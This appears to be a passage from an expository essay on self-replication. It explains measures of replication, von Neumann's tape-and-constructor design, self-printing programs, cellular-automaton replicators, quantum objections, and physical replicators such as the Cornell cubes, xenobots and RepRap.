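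Adams and Lipson work through a similar case, like a crystal growing in a solution where seeds can also form by chance. Adding a seed at the start scores 2.35 if the chance of one forming is 0.1 in each unit of time, but only 0.13 if the chance is 0.999. They intend the score to depend on the surroundings, just as a snowshoe hare replicates well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space.

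They also hoped that trivial replicators would score low, but this works only for patterns that would have appeared anyway. A factory that copies whatever is put into it could make thousands of copies of a uniquely designed vase. Without the original vase there would have been none, so the vase's score is infinite. Their other suggestion, to ask how much the surroundings must contain for a thing to reach a given score, is better. A cell needs raw materials and energy. A virus also needs a cell, so it is a more trivial replicator. The vase is trivial by this measure too, because it needs a factory that can copy anything.

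Chirikjian measures the object itself by its *degree of self-replication*, which is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of the parts it starts from. If the parts vary widely, the divisor is the complexity of the most complex part. Suppose complexity is the number of solid pieces, and a robot has 200 of them.

- If it copies itself by joining four ready-made modules of 50 pieces each, it scores 200 ÷ 50 = 4.
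- If it assembles all 200 pieces one at a time, it scores 200.
- If three of its modules are frames of 10 pieces each and the fourth is a motor unit of 170, it scores 200 ÷ 170, or about 1.2, because somebody else has already done most of the work.

Chirikjian suggests that the physical replicators built so far might score in the tens or hundreds. A bacterium might score in the millions if molecules such as amino acids count as its parts. On this view, a robot that joins a few modules together differs from a bacterium only in degree, which Denton denied.

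The score depends heavily on how one counts, as Chirikjian acknowledges. A microprocessor could count as one piece, or as billions if every transistor counts. Counting pieces also gives crystals an absurdly high score, since a grain of table salt contains roughly a billion billion ions. Chirikjian also gives the option of using the length of a computer program for making the object. The grain then scores far lower, because a short program can repeat one pattern many times. A virus's score depends on whether the host cell counts as part of the surroundings or as a supplied part. If it is a supplied part, the score falls below 1, because a cell is much more complex than a virus.

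Disorder among the parts is a separate difficulty, which Chirikjian measures by entropy. A robot that takes parts from a neat row has an easier task than one that must find them in a heap. If each of ten parts is equally likely to lie in any of eight orientations, the uncertainty is 3 bits per part and 30 bits in total. If the parts are symmetrical, so that only two orientations can be told apart, the total falls to 10 bits. Symmetrical parts therefore make replication easier, partly because there are fewer wrong ways to fit them together.

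*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, classifies physical replicators by more than a hundred properties rather than a single number. These include where the instructions are kept, how finished the supplied parts are, and whether the design can evolve. Listing properties separately is useful for a design that is strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a replicator might make all its parts from simple chemicals but receive every instruction by radio. It would have a high degree of self-replication by Chirikjian's ratio, but it could do nothing without its operator. Merkle saw this dependence as a safety feature, because such a machine stops when the broadcast does. The classification is much more detailed than a ratio, but it sets no threshold for what counts as replication, so it cannot settle the dispute between Denton and Kurzweil.

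### Seven cases

The table below applies the definitions to seven cases, most of which their authors did not classify. It omits Freitas and Merkle because their scheme does not determine whether a system counts as self-replicating.

Fire comes close to meeting Griesemer's definition. A spark is a burning piece of the parent fire, and it can grow into a fire that throws off sparks. But a fire's size and heat depend on its fuel and the wind, not on what lit it, so it has no code to pass on. Pieces of a broken crystal can also grow and break in turn.

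Doubrovinski's removal test gives different results for different viruses if a supply of host cells counts as part of the surroundings. In 1956, biochemists found that the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus can infect a plant without its protein coat, so removing the coat does not stop the copying. Influenza RNA, however, cannot start multiplying in a cell without an enzyme that the virus carries. A bacterium meets Doubrovinski's definition only approximately, because its daughter cells inherit some of its original machinery, including any damage to it.

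A mule is almost always sterile, though its cells divide normally. A computer virus copies its whole file, including its instructions, so it has a machine separate from those instructions only if the running program counts as one. A 3D printer can print some of its own parts, but people supply the rest and assemble the new printer. They can also copy the design files without using a printer.

| | Replicator (Dawkins) | Reproducer (Griesemer) | Kind of reproducer (Godfrey-Smith) | Code and machine (Doubrovinski) | With and without (Adams and Lipson) | Whole against parts (Chirikjian) |
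|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Its pattern is | Nearly, if it breaks | None | No | Positive, but low where seeds form anyway | Huge by number of pieces, low by program length |
| Fire | No | Nearly, through sparks | None | No | Positive where there is dry fuel | No clear parts to count |
| Biological virus | Its genes are | Yes, on his argument about HIV | Scaffolded | Depends on the virus | Positive where there are host cells | Below 1 if the cell is a supplied part |
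| Bacterium | Its genome is | Yes | Simple | Approximately | Positive where there are nutrients | Perhaps millions |
| Mule | Its genes are | No | None, though its cells reproduce | No | About zero | No replica to score |
| Computer virus | Yes | No, since no matter passes on | Scaffolded | Only if the running program is its machine | Positive on vulnerable computers | Unclear what the parts are |
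| 3D printer | Its design files are | No | Scaffolded | No | Positive if having one leads people to make more | Low while others supply the electronics |

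## Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds itself

Better engineering might one day let a 3D printer copy itself without people's help, but self-replication also seems to face a logical problem that no engineering could solve. A machine needs a plan to build anything complicated. To build a copy of itself, it would need a plan of the whole machine, including the plan. That plan would have to contain a plan of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

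John von Neumann showed how to avoid this regress in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from a broader version of the puzzle. A young rabbit is no simpler than its parents, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones. Yet a machine that makes another must hold a complete description of its product, as well as the equipment to carry the description out, so one would expect every product to be simpler than its maker, as a bolt is simpler than the lathe that turns it.

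Von Neumann later quantified the difficulty for machines that are patterns on a grid of cells. If the plan lists the state of every cell, a machine that fills a rectangle of *n* cells needs a plan of at least 2*n* + 12 cells. A machine of 10,000 cells would need a plan of at least 20,012 cells, which could not fit inside the machine. A plan that described both the machine and this first plan would need at least 60,036 cells, and it would still not include a description of itself.

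### The two uses of the tape

The design has four components. A constructor, A, reads a description on a tape and builds the machine it describes from a stock of ready-made parts. A copier, B, duplicates any tape, whatever is on it. A controller, C, starts the other two in the right order. The tape describes A, B and C, including the slot where a tape goes, but it does not describe itself. Replication then takes three steps:

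1. C starts A, which follows the tape as instructions and builds a new A, B and C with an empty slot.
2. C starts B, which copies the tape mark by mark, without acting on any of the marks.
3. C puts the copied tape into the empty slot and releases the new machine.

If T(X) stands for a tape that describes X, then (A + B + C) + T(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + T(A + B + C). This avoids the regress because the new machine gets its tape from the copier and not from the instructions. Similarly, a cook can bake a cake from a recipe and give a friend the cake and a photocopy of the recipe, without the recipe having to explain how to print recipes. A small copier can duplicate a very long tape, so the tape's length is not an obstacle.

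Von Neumann showed that the definitions are not circular. A designer can specify the constructor and the copier without knowing which machine they will be used to build, and then specify the controller. The designer writes the tape last, and adding it does not change the machine it describes.

Von Neumann gave two practical reasons for having the machine copy a tape instead of inspecting its own body. A tape is a single line, so the machine can easily keep track of what it has already recorded, which is hard to do with a body whose parts connect in every direction. Probing a working part may also set it off and change the body during the inspection, but reading a tape leaves it unchanged. He also suspected that a machine able to describe any other machine by examining it would run into logical paradoxes, but he did not prove this.

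Von Neumann first imagined a physical machine floating in a reservoir of parts. In talks to friends in June 1948, he listed eight kinds of part. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid girder, a welding device, a cutting device, and a "muscle" that contracts. The machine would identify whatever bumped into it by simple tests, since a signal passes through a signalling part but not through a girder, and a muscle shortens when stimulated. The tape would be a chain of girders, with a side girder attached for a 1 and none for a 0.

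Von Neumann's constructor is *universal*, meaning that it can build any machine from a description, using a fixed stock of parts. Universality does not guarantee that a machine can build itself. A steel machine that could make anything out of wood would be universal in a sense, but it could not make another steel machine. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quote a critic who makes this general point and says that von Neumann obscured it by considering only machines that are idle when construction ends. The critic also calls universality "absurdly overkill" if the goal is only self-replication.

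According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered replication alone trivial, since crystals also replicate, and wanted to find the least complexity machines need to evolve. To evolve, machines must also be able to pass on changes to their copies.

### Inheritance and DNA

If one mark on the tape changes by accident, the constructor builds the offspring to the altered description, and the copier puts the altered mark on the offspring's tape, so later generations have it too. As in Doubrovinski's definition, the offspring does not usually inherit damage to the parent's body. The exception is damage to the copier, because a damaged copier might put errors on every tape it makes.

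Most changes to the description of A, B or C would leave the offspring unable to replicate. But the tape can also describe a device, F, that plays no part in replication, and the machine will then build an F along with each copy of itself. If F makes bolts, a change in its description might produce descendants that replicate as before but make longer bolts. Von Neumann compared this to a gene, which he thought typically reproduces itself and also causes an enzyme to be produced.

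When he gave the lecture, biologists had known for only four years that DNA carried hereditary information, and Watson and Crick did not publish its structure until 1953. He nevertheless compared his tape to the genes and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material when cells multiply. The parallel was close, because cells also use DNA in two ways. Before a bacterium divides, enzymes copy its DNA letter by letter, regardless of what the letters code for. To make a protein, the cell transcribes a stretch of DNA into RNA, and a ribosome then reads the RNA three letters at a time, adding one amino acid for each triplet.

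The biologist Sydney Brenner retells von Neumann's scheme in interviews for Web of Stories, one of them titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right". DNA is only the plan, and it does nothing without a cell's enzymes and ribosomes. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had mistakenly described chromosomes in 1944 as both the plan and the builder.

Von Neumann also saw where the comparison fails. He thought a natural gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete description of what it helps to produce. This is true of animals, whose DNA does not list the position of every cell in the body. He considered such shortcuts very important but did not try to include them. Another difference is that his constructor uses the description to build everything except the tape, whereas a daughter bacterium inherits some of its parent's machinery.

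### Sentences and programs that print themselves

The same double use appears in a single sentence:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print an exact copy of it. The words outside the quotation marks correspond to the machine, and the words inside them correspond to the tape. Printing the quoted words without quotation marks produces a new machine, and printing them again with quotation marks produces a new tape.

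A program can do this without a human reader. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name *s*. The second line prints that text as a template, with a copy of the text, in quotation marks, where the template has `%r`. The code `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single `%`. The output is the program itself. The program never reads its own file, just as von Neumann's machine never inspects its own body.

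The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938. In plain words, his recursion theorem states that if a program could do some task when given a copy of its own text, then another program can do the same task with its own text without anybody giving it a copy. In symbols, let φₑ(y) be the output of program *e* on input *y*. For every computable function *g*(*x*, *y*), there is a program *e* such that

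φₑ(y) = g(e, y) for every y.

If *g*(*x*, *y*) is *x*, *e* is a program that prints itself. If *g*(*x*, *y*) is the number of characters in *x*, *e* prints its own length.

The proof uses the text of one program twice, once as instructions to run and once as data for those instructions. For any program *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the program that takes an input *y* and runs *x* on the pair (*x*, *y*), so that *x* receives its own text. Producing *s*(*x*) from *x* is routine editing. Let *m* be a program that computes *g*(*s*(*x*), *y*) from *x* and *y*, and let *e* be *s*(*m*). On input *y*, *e* runs *m* on the pair (*m*, *y*), which gives *g*(*s*(*m*), *y*). Since *s*(*m*) is *e*, this equals *g*(*e*, *y*), as the theorem requires.

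Kleene's theorem helps to answer an objection by Robert Rosen, who argued in 1959 that a self-reproducing machine involves a paradox. Rosen treated a machine as a function that turns inputs into outputs. To define a function, one must first specify the set that its outputs come from. But a machine that reproduces itself would be one of its own outputs, so neither the function nor the set could be specified first. Standard set theory does rule out a function that is among its own outputs.

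Rosen's paradox mistakenly identifies a machine with the function it carries out. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, but they are different objects. A replicating machine produces an arrangement of parts, and one can define the set of all possible arrangements before choosing one as the machine. Similarly, a self-printing program outputs its own text *e*, not the function φₑ that it computes. The paradox therefore rules out a particular mathematical description of self-reproduction, and von Neumann's machine does not fit that description.

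### Machines on a grid

The floating parts were hard to treat rigorously, because von Neumann would have had to specify exactly how they moved and collided. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid instead, and in 1952 and 1953 von Neumann designed a cellular automaton made of square cells, each with 29 possible states. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Some states carry pulses in one direction, like wires, and others combine or split pulses. One state is blank. A constructor extends an arm into a blank region and sends pulses along it that turn blank cells into parts of the new machine. Von Neumann left the design unfinished, and Burks completed it in outline.

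Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first full implementation decades later, in 1994, and Pesavento described it in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995). They added three states to von Neumann's 29, mainly so that signals could cross, and this made the constructor much smaller.

In Pesavento's design, a cell on the tape is a 1 if it is a downward "wire" and a 0 if it is blank. To read a cell, the machine sends the pulses 10101 through it. They come back unchanged from a 1, but a 0 returns only a single pulse. Reading a 0 also turns it into a 1, so the machine must then restore it. The machine goes through the tape several times, first to find where the new tape should go, then to measure the tape's length, then to copy it, and finally to build the new body and start it with a pulse. The sequence 11011 on the tape switches the machine from one stage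 to the next. The machine copies the tape before it builds the body, the reverse of the order in von Neumann's 1948 lecture, but the result is the same.

The body of this pattern has 6,329 cells, in a rectangle of 97 by 170, and its tape has 145,315. Making a copy takes about 63 billion steps, which would take two years on a computer running 1,000 steps a second. Pesavento and Nobili published the design before they had seen it finish. Later software exploits repetition in the grid and completes the run in minutes. The parent does not return to its starting state, so it can make only one copy. In 2008 William Buckley published a replicator that works under von Neumann's original 29-state rule and can copy itself more than once.

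Langton's loop of 1984 is far smaller, with only 86 cells, and copies itself in 151 steps. Langton based it on a component from an eight-state automaton by Edgar Codd, who had already simplified von Neumann's rule. The loop is a small square with an arm, and a sequence of signals circulates inside it. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy keeps circulating, and the other travels down the arm, where it makes the tip grow or turn left. The sequence describes just one side and one corner, so it has to go round four times to make a new square. After three left turns, the arm meets itself and closes, and the new loop separates with its own set of signals inside. Like von Neumann's tape, the signals are both carried out as instructions and copied into the new machine.

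| Pattern | States per cell | Cells in the body | Cells in the tape | Steps to make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesavento and Nobili, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Langton, 1984 | 8 | 86 in all | None separate | 151 |

Langton gave up universal construction. His loop can build only another loop, so its code has no room for an additional device like F, and it has almost no scope for useful mutations. Pesavento notes that Langton had shown that a pattern can reproduce itself without being able to build everything else. In 1989 John Byl made a smaller loop of 12 cells that copies itself in 25 steps.

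Von Neumann guessed in 1949 that a machine able to build its equal would need millions of parts. Even Pesavento's pattern has far fewer, with about 152,000 cells including the tape, although a cell with 32 states is hardly comparable to a physical part such as a girder. Langton's loop makes the guess look far too high for replication alone. But even the large patterns are inadequate for evolution, because they are so fragile that most changes destroy them. Pesavento concedes that rigid machines like his, which cannot tolerate faults, are poor models of living things.

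These small sizes are also a little misleading. Langton chose his grid's roughly 190 rules to suit his loop, so much of the ingenuity is in the rules rather than the pattern. Von Neumann and Pesavento also chose their rules to suit construction. A sceptic could say that machines replicate in these worlds only because somebody designed the laws of nature for them, and that the laws of our world may make replication harder.

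### Wigner's argument

The physicist Eugene Wigner argued in 1961 that, under the known laws of quantum theory, a self-reproducing organism would be "infinitely unlikely" unless the laws were tailored to permit it. He concluded that physics needed additional "biotonic" laws before it could explain life.

In its simplest form, Wigner's argument is that reproduction must satisfy far more equations than there are unknowns. Suppose it takes *N* numbers to specify the quantum state of the organism and *R* numbers to specify what remains after it has reproduced. The food has to become both the offspring and the remainder, so it takes *NR* numbers. For one organism and its food to turn into two organisms and the remainder, *N*²*R* equations must hold, but there are only *N* + *NR* + *R* numbers to adjust. If *N* and *R* are both 10, that makes 1,000 equations in 120 unknowns. If nature's law of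 motion were picked at random, the equations would almost certainly have no solution. He reached the same conclusion for an organism that could be in any of many states, as long as those states were a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in.

The mathematical physicist John Baez criticised Wigner's argument in 1989 because Wigner had fixed in advance which part of the world was the organism, which was food and which was waste. Baez proved that under almost every law there is *some* way to divide the world so that a single state replicates, given a particular starting condition. Chiara Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, agrees with him about the fixed division but does not think his theorem refutes Wigner, who could answer that the special starting condition is itself infinitely unlikely. She adds that exact replication of a single state is too strict a model of life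 because it does not allow for evolution.

Marletto has two better objections of her own. First, if Wigner's argument worked, it would rule out every kind of specialised construction, since a car factory also turns raw materials into a very small fraction of their possible arrangements. Second, a law can be untypical, meaning that few laws picked at random would resemble it, without containing the design of anything. The known laws allow simple, general steps, such as one molecule snapping into place against another, which are as useful for making other things as for making a bacterium. The order of the steps is specific to the bacterium, and its DNA can hold that order. A tape can therefore contain the information that Wigner assumed only the laws could contain.

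Marletto's positive case uses constructor theory, an approach to physics that she developed with David Deutsch. It states laws in terms of which transformations are possible or impossible, rather than as predictions from a starting state. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and can do so again. Marletto asks whether accurate self-reproduction is possible under "no-design laws", under which raw materials can do only simple things on their own and cannot assemble directly into a bacterium.

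She concludes that it is possible, provided that the laws allow matter to store digital information, and that it *requires* von Neumann's division between tape and machine. She argues that a machine doing anything complicated must break the job into simple steps, so something in it has to specify their order. Machines also wear out, so they have to renew this recipe along with everything else. By assumption, the recipe cannot come from the laws, and explaining it by another recipe would start a regress. The machine must therefore copy it blindly, one unit at a time.

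The units must also be digital for the machine to correct its errors. A smudged 1 is still recognisable if a mark can only be 0 or 1, but if a mark can have any length, the machine cannot detect that one has drifted from 5.00 to 5.01 millimetres. Marletto rejects copying the body directly for a similar reason. A scanner copying a bacterium without a recipe could not distinguish mistakes from correct features, so the errors would accumulate.

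Her argument is persuasive for anything as intricate as a bacterium, but it works by eliminating alternatives, so it depends on her having considered them all. It also applies only to accurate replication. She accepts that crystals and short strands of RNA replicate crudely without separate machinery, and she uses such cases to explain how evolution could have started. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) restates the result and proposes experiments on whether life's persistence depends on this kind of information, but says they would not verify the theory as a whole.

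Another quantum objection is based on the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any device that can perfectly copy arbitrary quantum states. Arun Pati and Samuel Braunstein argued that this prevents a universal constructor with finite resources from reproducing itself. Marletto replies that reproduction does not require copying an exact quantum state. A bacterium's atoms are never all in the same state as its parent's, but it still counts as offspring if it has the properties that make something a bacterium. An organism also does not need to be able to build everything in order to reproduce.

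She also gives a quantum model of von Neumann's scheme. Each mark on the tape is a quantum bit in one of two fully distinguishable states, and the no-cloning theorem allows such states to be copied. A standard operation flips a blank bit if the matching bit on the tape is a 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Repeating this along the tape duplicates it. Another operation then builds the body that the tape specifies. The model refutes the claim that quantum theory forbids self-reproduction, but it is not an engineering design, because it represents the entire construction of the body by a single symbol.

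### Ready-made parts

Von Neumann's design proves that no logical barrier prevents a machine from building a complete copy of itself, including its plan. This bears on Denton's case because the floating machine, with its ready-made girders and muscles, is a machine even in his narrow sense. Denton's remark that no machine *had* replicated even slightly was about machines that people had built, so the design does not contradict it. Langton's loops, which ran on computers in the 1980s, contradict the remark if a pattern on a simulated grid counts as a machine.

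Von Neumann's design does not weaken Denton's other claim, that the parts of an organism make one another, because the constructor only joins supplied parts together and nothing in the machine makes a muscle or a switch. Von Neumann admitted in 1949 that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. As with Chirikjian's ratio, the result is less impressive if the supplied parts are already complicated, but if the reservoir contained only atoms, the designer would first have to work out most of chemistry. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his advice to use common sense in "choosing the parts neither too large nor too small".

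Von Neumann also ignored fuel in his first design. He intended to deal with it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts, in which case the machine would find charged batteries floating in the reservoir.

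## Physical machines that have copied themselves

Von Neumann never built his floating machine, but several people have since built devices that copy themselves. Most of these devices start from parts that are already complicated, and people do some of the work in every case. How strongly they count against Denton's remark that no machine replicates depends on what people supplied and how much the device did itself.

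### Blocks and cubes

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made the simplest of these devices in the 1950s, from wooden blocks with hooks on their edges. The blocks stand in a row in a narrow tray. When the tray is shaken from side to side, upright blocks only bump into one another. But if the tray also holds two blocks that are tilted and hooked together, the shaking presses loose blocks against this pair, which tilts them and makes them hook together in the same way. Blocks can hook together in two ways, and each kind of pair produces only pairs of the same kind.

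Penrose cut all the blocks and provided all the energy. Each pair passes on only one bit of information, which is how its blocks are hooked together out of two possible ways. Still, the pairs produce separate copies, which a growing crystal does not.

Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, described a robot that copies itself by lifting the parts into place. They built it at Cornell University with Hod Lipson. The robot is a stack of four identical cubes, each about ten centimetres wide. The university's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains how it works. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, so a stack can bend, and electromagnets on its faces grip and release other cubes. The robot bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then fetch more from "feeding stations" and add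 them to the one on the table. A stack cannot reach over another stack of the same height, so the new robot has to help by standing itself up. A copy takes two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

People put the cubes at the feeding stations, and the robot draws its power through contacts in the table. Each robot is a stack of four cubes, so each copy uses four new ones. The release describes only one round of copying.

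Each supplied cube has a motor, magnets and a microprocessor that already holds the complete program for replication, so the parent never copies its instructions. Von Neumann's machine has to duplicate its tape, but the people who made the cubes did the equivalent in advance. The parent contributes only the arrangement, a stack of four cubes.

Chirikjian, whose group had built replicating robots out of Lego, criticised the Cornell robot on these grounds. He told Peter Weiss of Science News that it assembles complex starting materials in a trivial way, and that it would be more impressive to start with simple parts and end with something complex. The robot scores 4 on his ratio of whole to parts. It does better on Griesemer's requirement that offspring contain some of their parent's matter, because the new stack includes a cube from the old one. But that cube is the same as those at the feeding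 stations, so the copy would work equally well with one of those instead.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted robots to build large structures faster by replicating. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, designed a robot that moves like an inchworm over a lattice of open blocks and adds blocks to it. One robot takes about 16 times as long to build a cube with sides twice as long, because it has to place eight times as many blocks and carry each about twice as far. If the robots also double their own number, the time increases only eightfold. If they can also build larger robots that carry many blocks at once, it increases fourfold.

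The swarm replicated itself only in a simulation, although the paper's title calls it self-replicating. Neil Gershenfeld, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a fully autonomous system was still years away. The physical robot could not build another because the magnets joining its modules were too weak, according to Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*. The three researchers replaced the magnetic joints with solder, which the robot melts with electric heat and then lets cool, and in 2024 they reported that one physical robot had assembled a second.

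That robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person fed in the modules one at a time, and the robot stacked them. Each solder joint took about six minutes. The new robot needed its own power connection after its first module was in place, and towards the end it had to move itself within the first robot's reach. A central computer planned the movements. The two robots then built a small beam together, but Smith and colleagues do not report that either of them built a third robot. When a robot walked back and forth along a row of blocks, 7.1% of its attempts failed, mainly because it could not detect a missed step.

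### Clusters of frog cells

Xenobots, small moving bodies made of frog cells, have replicated for more generations than either of these robots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) let stem cells from early frog embryos stick together in balls of about 3,000 cells. Within days the balls grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let them swim. The researchers put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. The swimming balls pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and over five days the larger piles developed into new balls that could also swim.

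Whether xenobots are machines depends on the definition of a machine, and their makers disagree about the word "xenobot" itself. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman treats "xenobot" as another name for a reconfigurable organism, Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism, and Blackiston avoids the term.

The researchers also watched dishes of loose cells with no swimming balls in them, and no new balls formed. Adams and Lipson's measure is based on this comparison between what happens with the parent present and what happens without it. The result shows that currents or chance collisions in the dish were not enough to produce new balls without the parents.

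In four of five trials, the balls produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring were smaller and fewer in each generation, until they were too small to swim. Kriegman and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better shape in simulation, and it found a C, whose open mouth collects loose cells. They cut C-shaped xenobots by hand, and three trials with these ran for two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the shortest trial. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only eight trials in all, run at various densities of loose cells.

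C-shaped xenobots made larger offspring than ball-shaped ones did, and trials with larger first offspring tended to last for more generations. The better design therefore delayed the decline but did not end it. The offspring of C-shaped parents were balls and did not inherit the C shape, so evolution could not build on the improvement.

People did much of the work between generations. They moved the offspring to a clean dish, waited for them to mature, chose the 12 largest and surrounded them with fresh cells they had prepared from 30 embryos. The parents only had to push loose cells together, because cells from these embryos stick to each other and develop into a swimming ball once they touch. Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary reproduction, in which parents usually contribute some of their own material.

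Kriegman and colleagues found nothing in a xenobot that clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or blueprint. Each loose cell already contains frog DNA and the machinery to use it, much as each Cornell cube already contains its program. A xenobot does not feed, and it falls apart after about two weeks, when the energy stored in the egg runs out. The supply of cells depends on ordinary frog reproduction.

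### Robots that grow and mend

Denton also listed regeneration among the abilities that machines lack, and Lipson's later group at Columbia University has worked on something similar. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues describe robots they built from motorised bars that extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. They call a robot's growth *metabolism* if the robot gets no physical help except from other robots made of the same components, and if its surroundings supply only energy and robots or robot parts.

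A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into one flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a gentle downward slope.

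The conditions rule out physical help but allow outside control, and a person at a keyboard directed the bars in every physical experiment. The researchers made 37 attempts to fold the flat shape into a tetrahedron. They moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls, and they succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, in which the bars received random commands, the flat shape formed 44.3% of the time and the tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues infer from the operator's success that bars moving at random could eventually form the tetrahedron too. The inference is weak, because a practised operator can do many things that would hardly ever happen by chance.

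The experiment on repair comes closer to what Denton had in mind. A bar with a nearly empty battery contracts, releases its magnets and drops off. The researchers triggered this in the bar that a tetrahedron was using as a walking stick, after the robot had attached itself to a spare bar. The old bar rolled away down the slope, and the tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the spare and walked on. The robot needed an identical bar within reach to replace the lost one, whereas a flatworm that regrows its head makes the new tissue itself.

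One experiment came close to copying. A tetrahedron with a seventh bar as a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a joint between a triangle and a star below. The lower bars could then close up into a second tetrahedron, which crawled away. This worked in three of ten attempts after the last change to the set-up. The new tetrahedron would have been a complete copy of its helper if it had then picked up a seventh bar. A tetrahedron did this in the main experiment, but the group did not combine the two steps.

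### Making parts

Unlike these robots, a 3D printer called RepRap makes some of its own parts, although it cannot put them together. Adrian Bowyer began the project at the University of Bath in 2005 and made the design free for anyone to use. The printer builds objects from layers of melted plastic, including many of the brackets and other fittings for another RepRap. In 2008 one printer made a full set of these plastic parts, and people assembled them into a second printer with bought motors, electronics and metal rods. Within minutes of being completed, the second printer had made a part for a third. Since then, hobbyists have printed parts for each other's machines over many generations.

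| Device | What it copied | What people supplied | Generations | What else people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | One of two ways to hook a pair | Cut wooden blocks | Until the loose blocks run out | Shook the tray |
| Cornell cubes | A stack of four | Cubes with motor, magnets and program | One | Powered the table |
| MIT robot | A chain of eight modules | Motorised modules | One | Connected the power and programmed the movements |
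| Xenobots | A swimming ball of cells | Living frog cells | One to four | Moved and selected the offspring |
| Columbia bars | Nothing in full | Motorised bars with batteries | None | Steered by keyboard |
| RepRap | Its plastic parts | Plastic, motors, electronics and metal parts | Many | Assembled every printer |

A machine's *parts closure* is the share of its own components that it can make, measured by number or by mass. Early RepRaps made roughly half of their parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, and a much smaller share with those included. The Cornell and MIT robots make none of their own parts, so their parts closure is zero. Parts closure does not measure the ability to assemble a copy, which a complete replicator would also need.

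Engineers examined parts closure closely in the summer of 1980, when NASA held a study on automation in space at Santa Clara University. One proposal was a factory on the Moon that would build more factories from lunar soil. Mobile machines would focus sunlight with mirrors to melt the soil into a hard floor. Other machines would refine the soil into metals, cast parts from metal or molten rock in plaster moulds, and cut and weld them with lasers. Electric carts would carry the parts, and a canopy of solar cells would provide power.

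The designers did not expect the factory to make everything. They included a machine for making microchips but considered it more speculative than the rest, and suggested that sending chips from Earth might be more practical. They compared such imports to vitamins, which the body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

Suppose that such a factory weighs 100 tonnes and has a parts closure of 96% by mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. If every factory makes one copy a year, one factory will become 1,024 in ten years. The 1,023 new ones will have needed 4,092 tonnes of imports, about half of it in the last year. If the Earth can send only 4 tonnes a year, there will be just one new factory a year, however fast the existing ones work. Any closure below 100% therefore makes growth depend on the supply of imports. Raising closure to 99.9% would cut the imports needed for each copy to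 100 kilograms.

The last few per cent are the hardest to close because a machine added to make a missing part also has to be copied, so it helps only if it replaces more imports than it needs. Suppose the engineers try to save 2 of the 4 tonnes of imports by adding a 10-tonne plant to the factory. If the plant contains 3 tonnes of parts that the factory cannot make, each copy needs 5 tonnes of imports instead of 4. Closure falls from 96% to about 95.5%, even though the factory makes more kinds of part.

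Chips are especially hard for a lunar factory to make. Moon rock contains plenty of silicon, but a chip factory has to make it extremely pure, print patterns on it far finer than a hair, and keep out almost every speck of dust. The largest machines for printing these patterns weigh well over 100 tonnes each, more than the whole lunar factory in the example. A lunar factory could use much cruder chips than those in a modern phone, but even those need pure chemicals, precise optics and clean rooms. Measuring closure by mass understates the problem, because a few kilograms of chips can require more equipment than many tonnes of girders.

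A traditional workshop avoids this problem by using people instead of chips. No single machine tool can make all of its own parts, but about a dozen kinds, such as lathes and milling machines, can together make nearly all of theirs. Skilled workers have to run the machines and assemble the parts. Replacing the workers with computers would let the workshop control itself, but would lower its parts closure because it would then need chips it can't make.

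### A bacterium on sugar and salts

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live in water with only glucose and a few simple salts, dividing about once an hour. Glucose is its fuel and main raw material, and the salts provide nitrogen, phosphorus, sulphur and metals. It makes all twenty of the amino acids in its proteins, the letters of its DNA and RNA, and the fatty molecules of its membrane, although it grows faster if it finds them ready-made.

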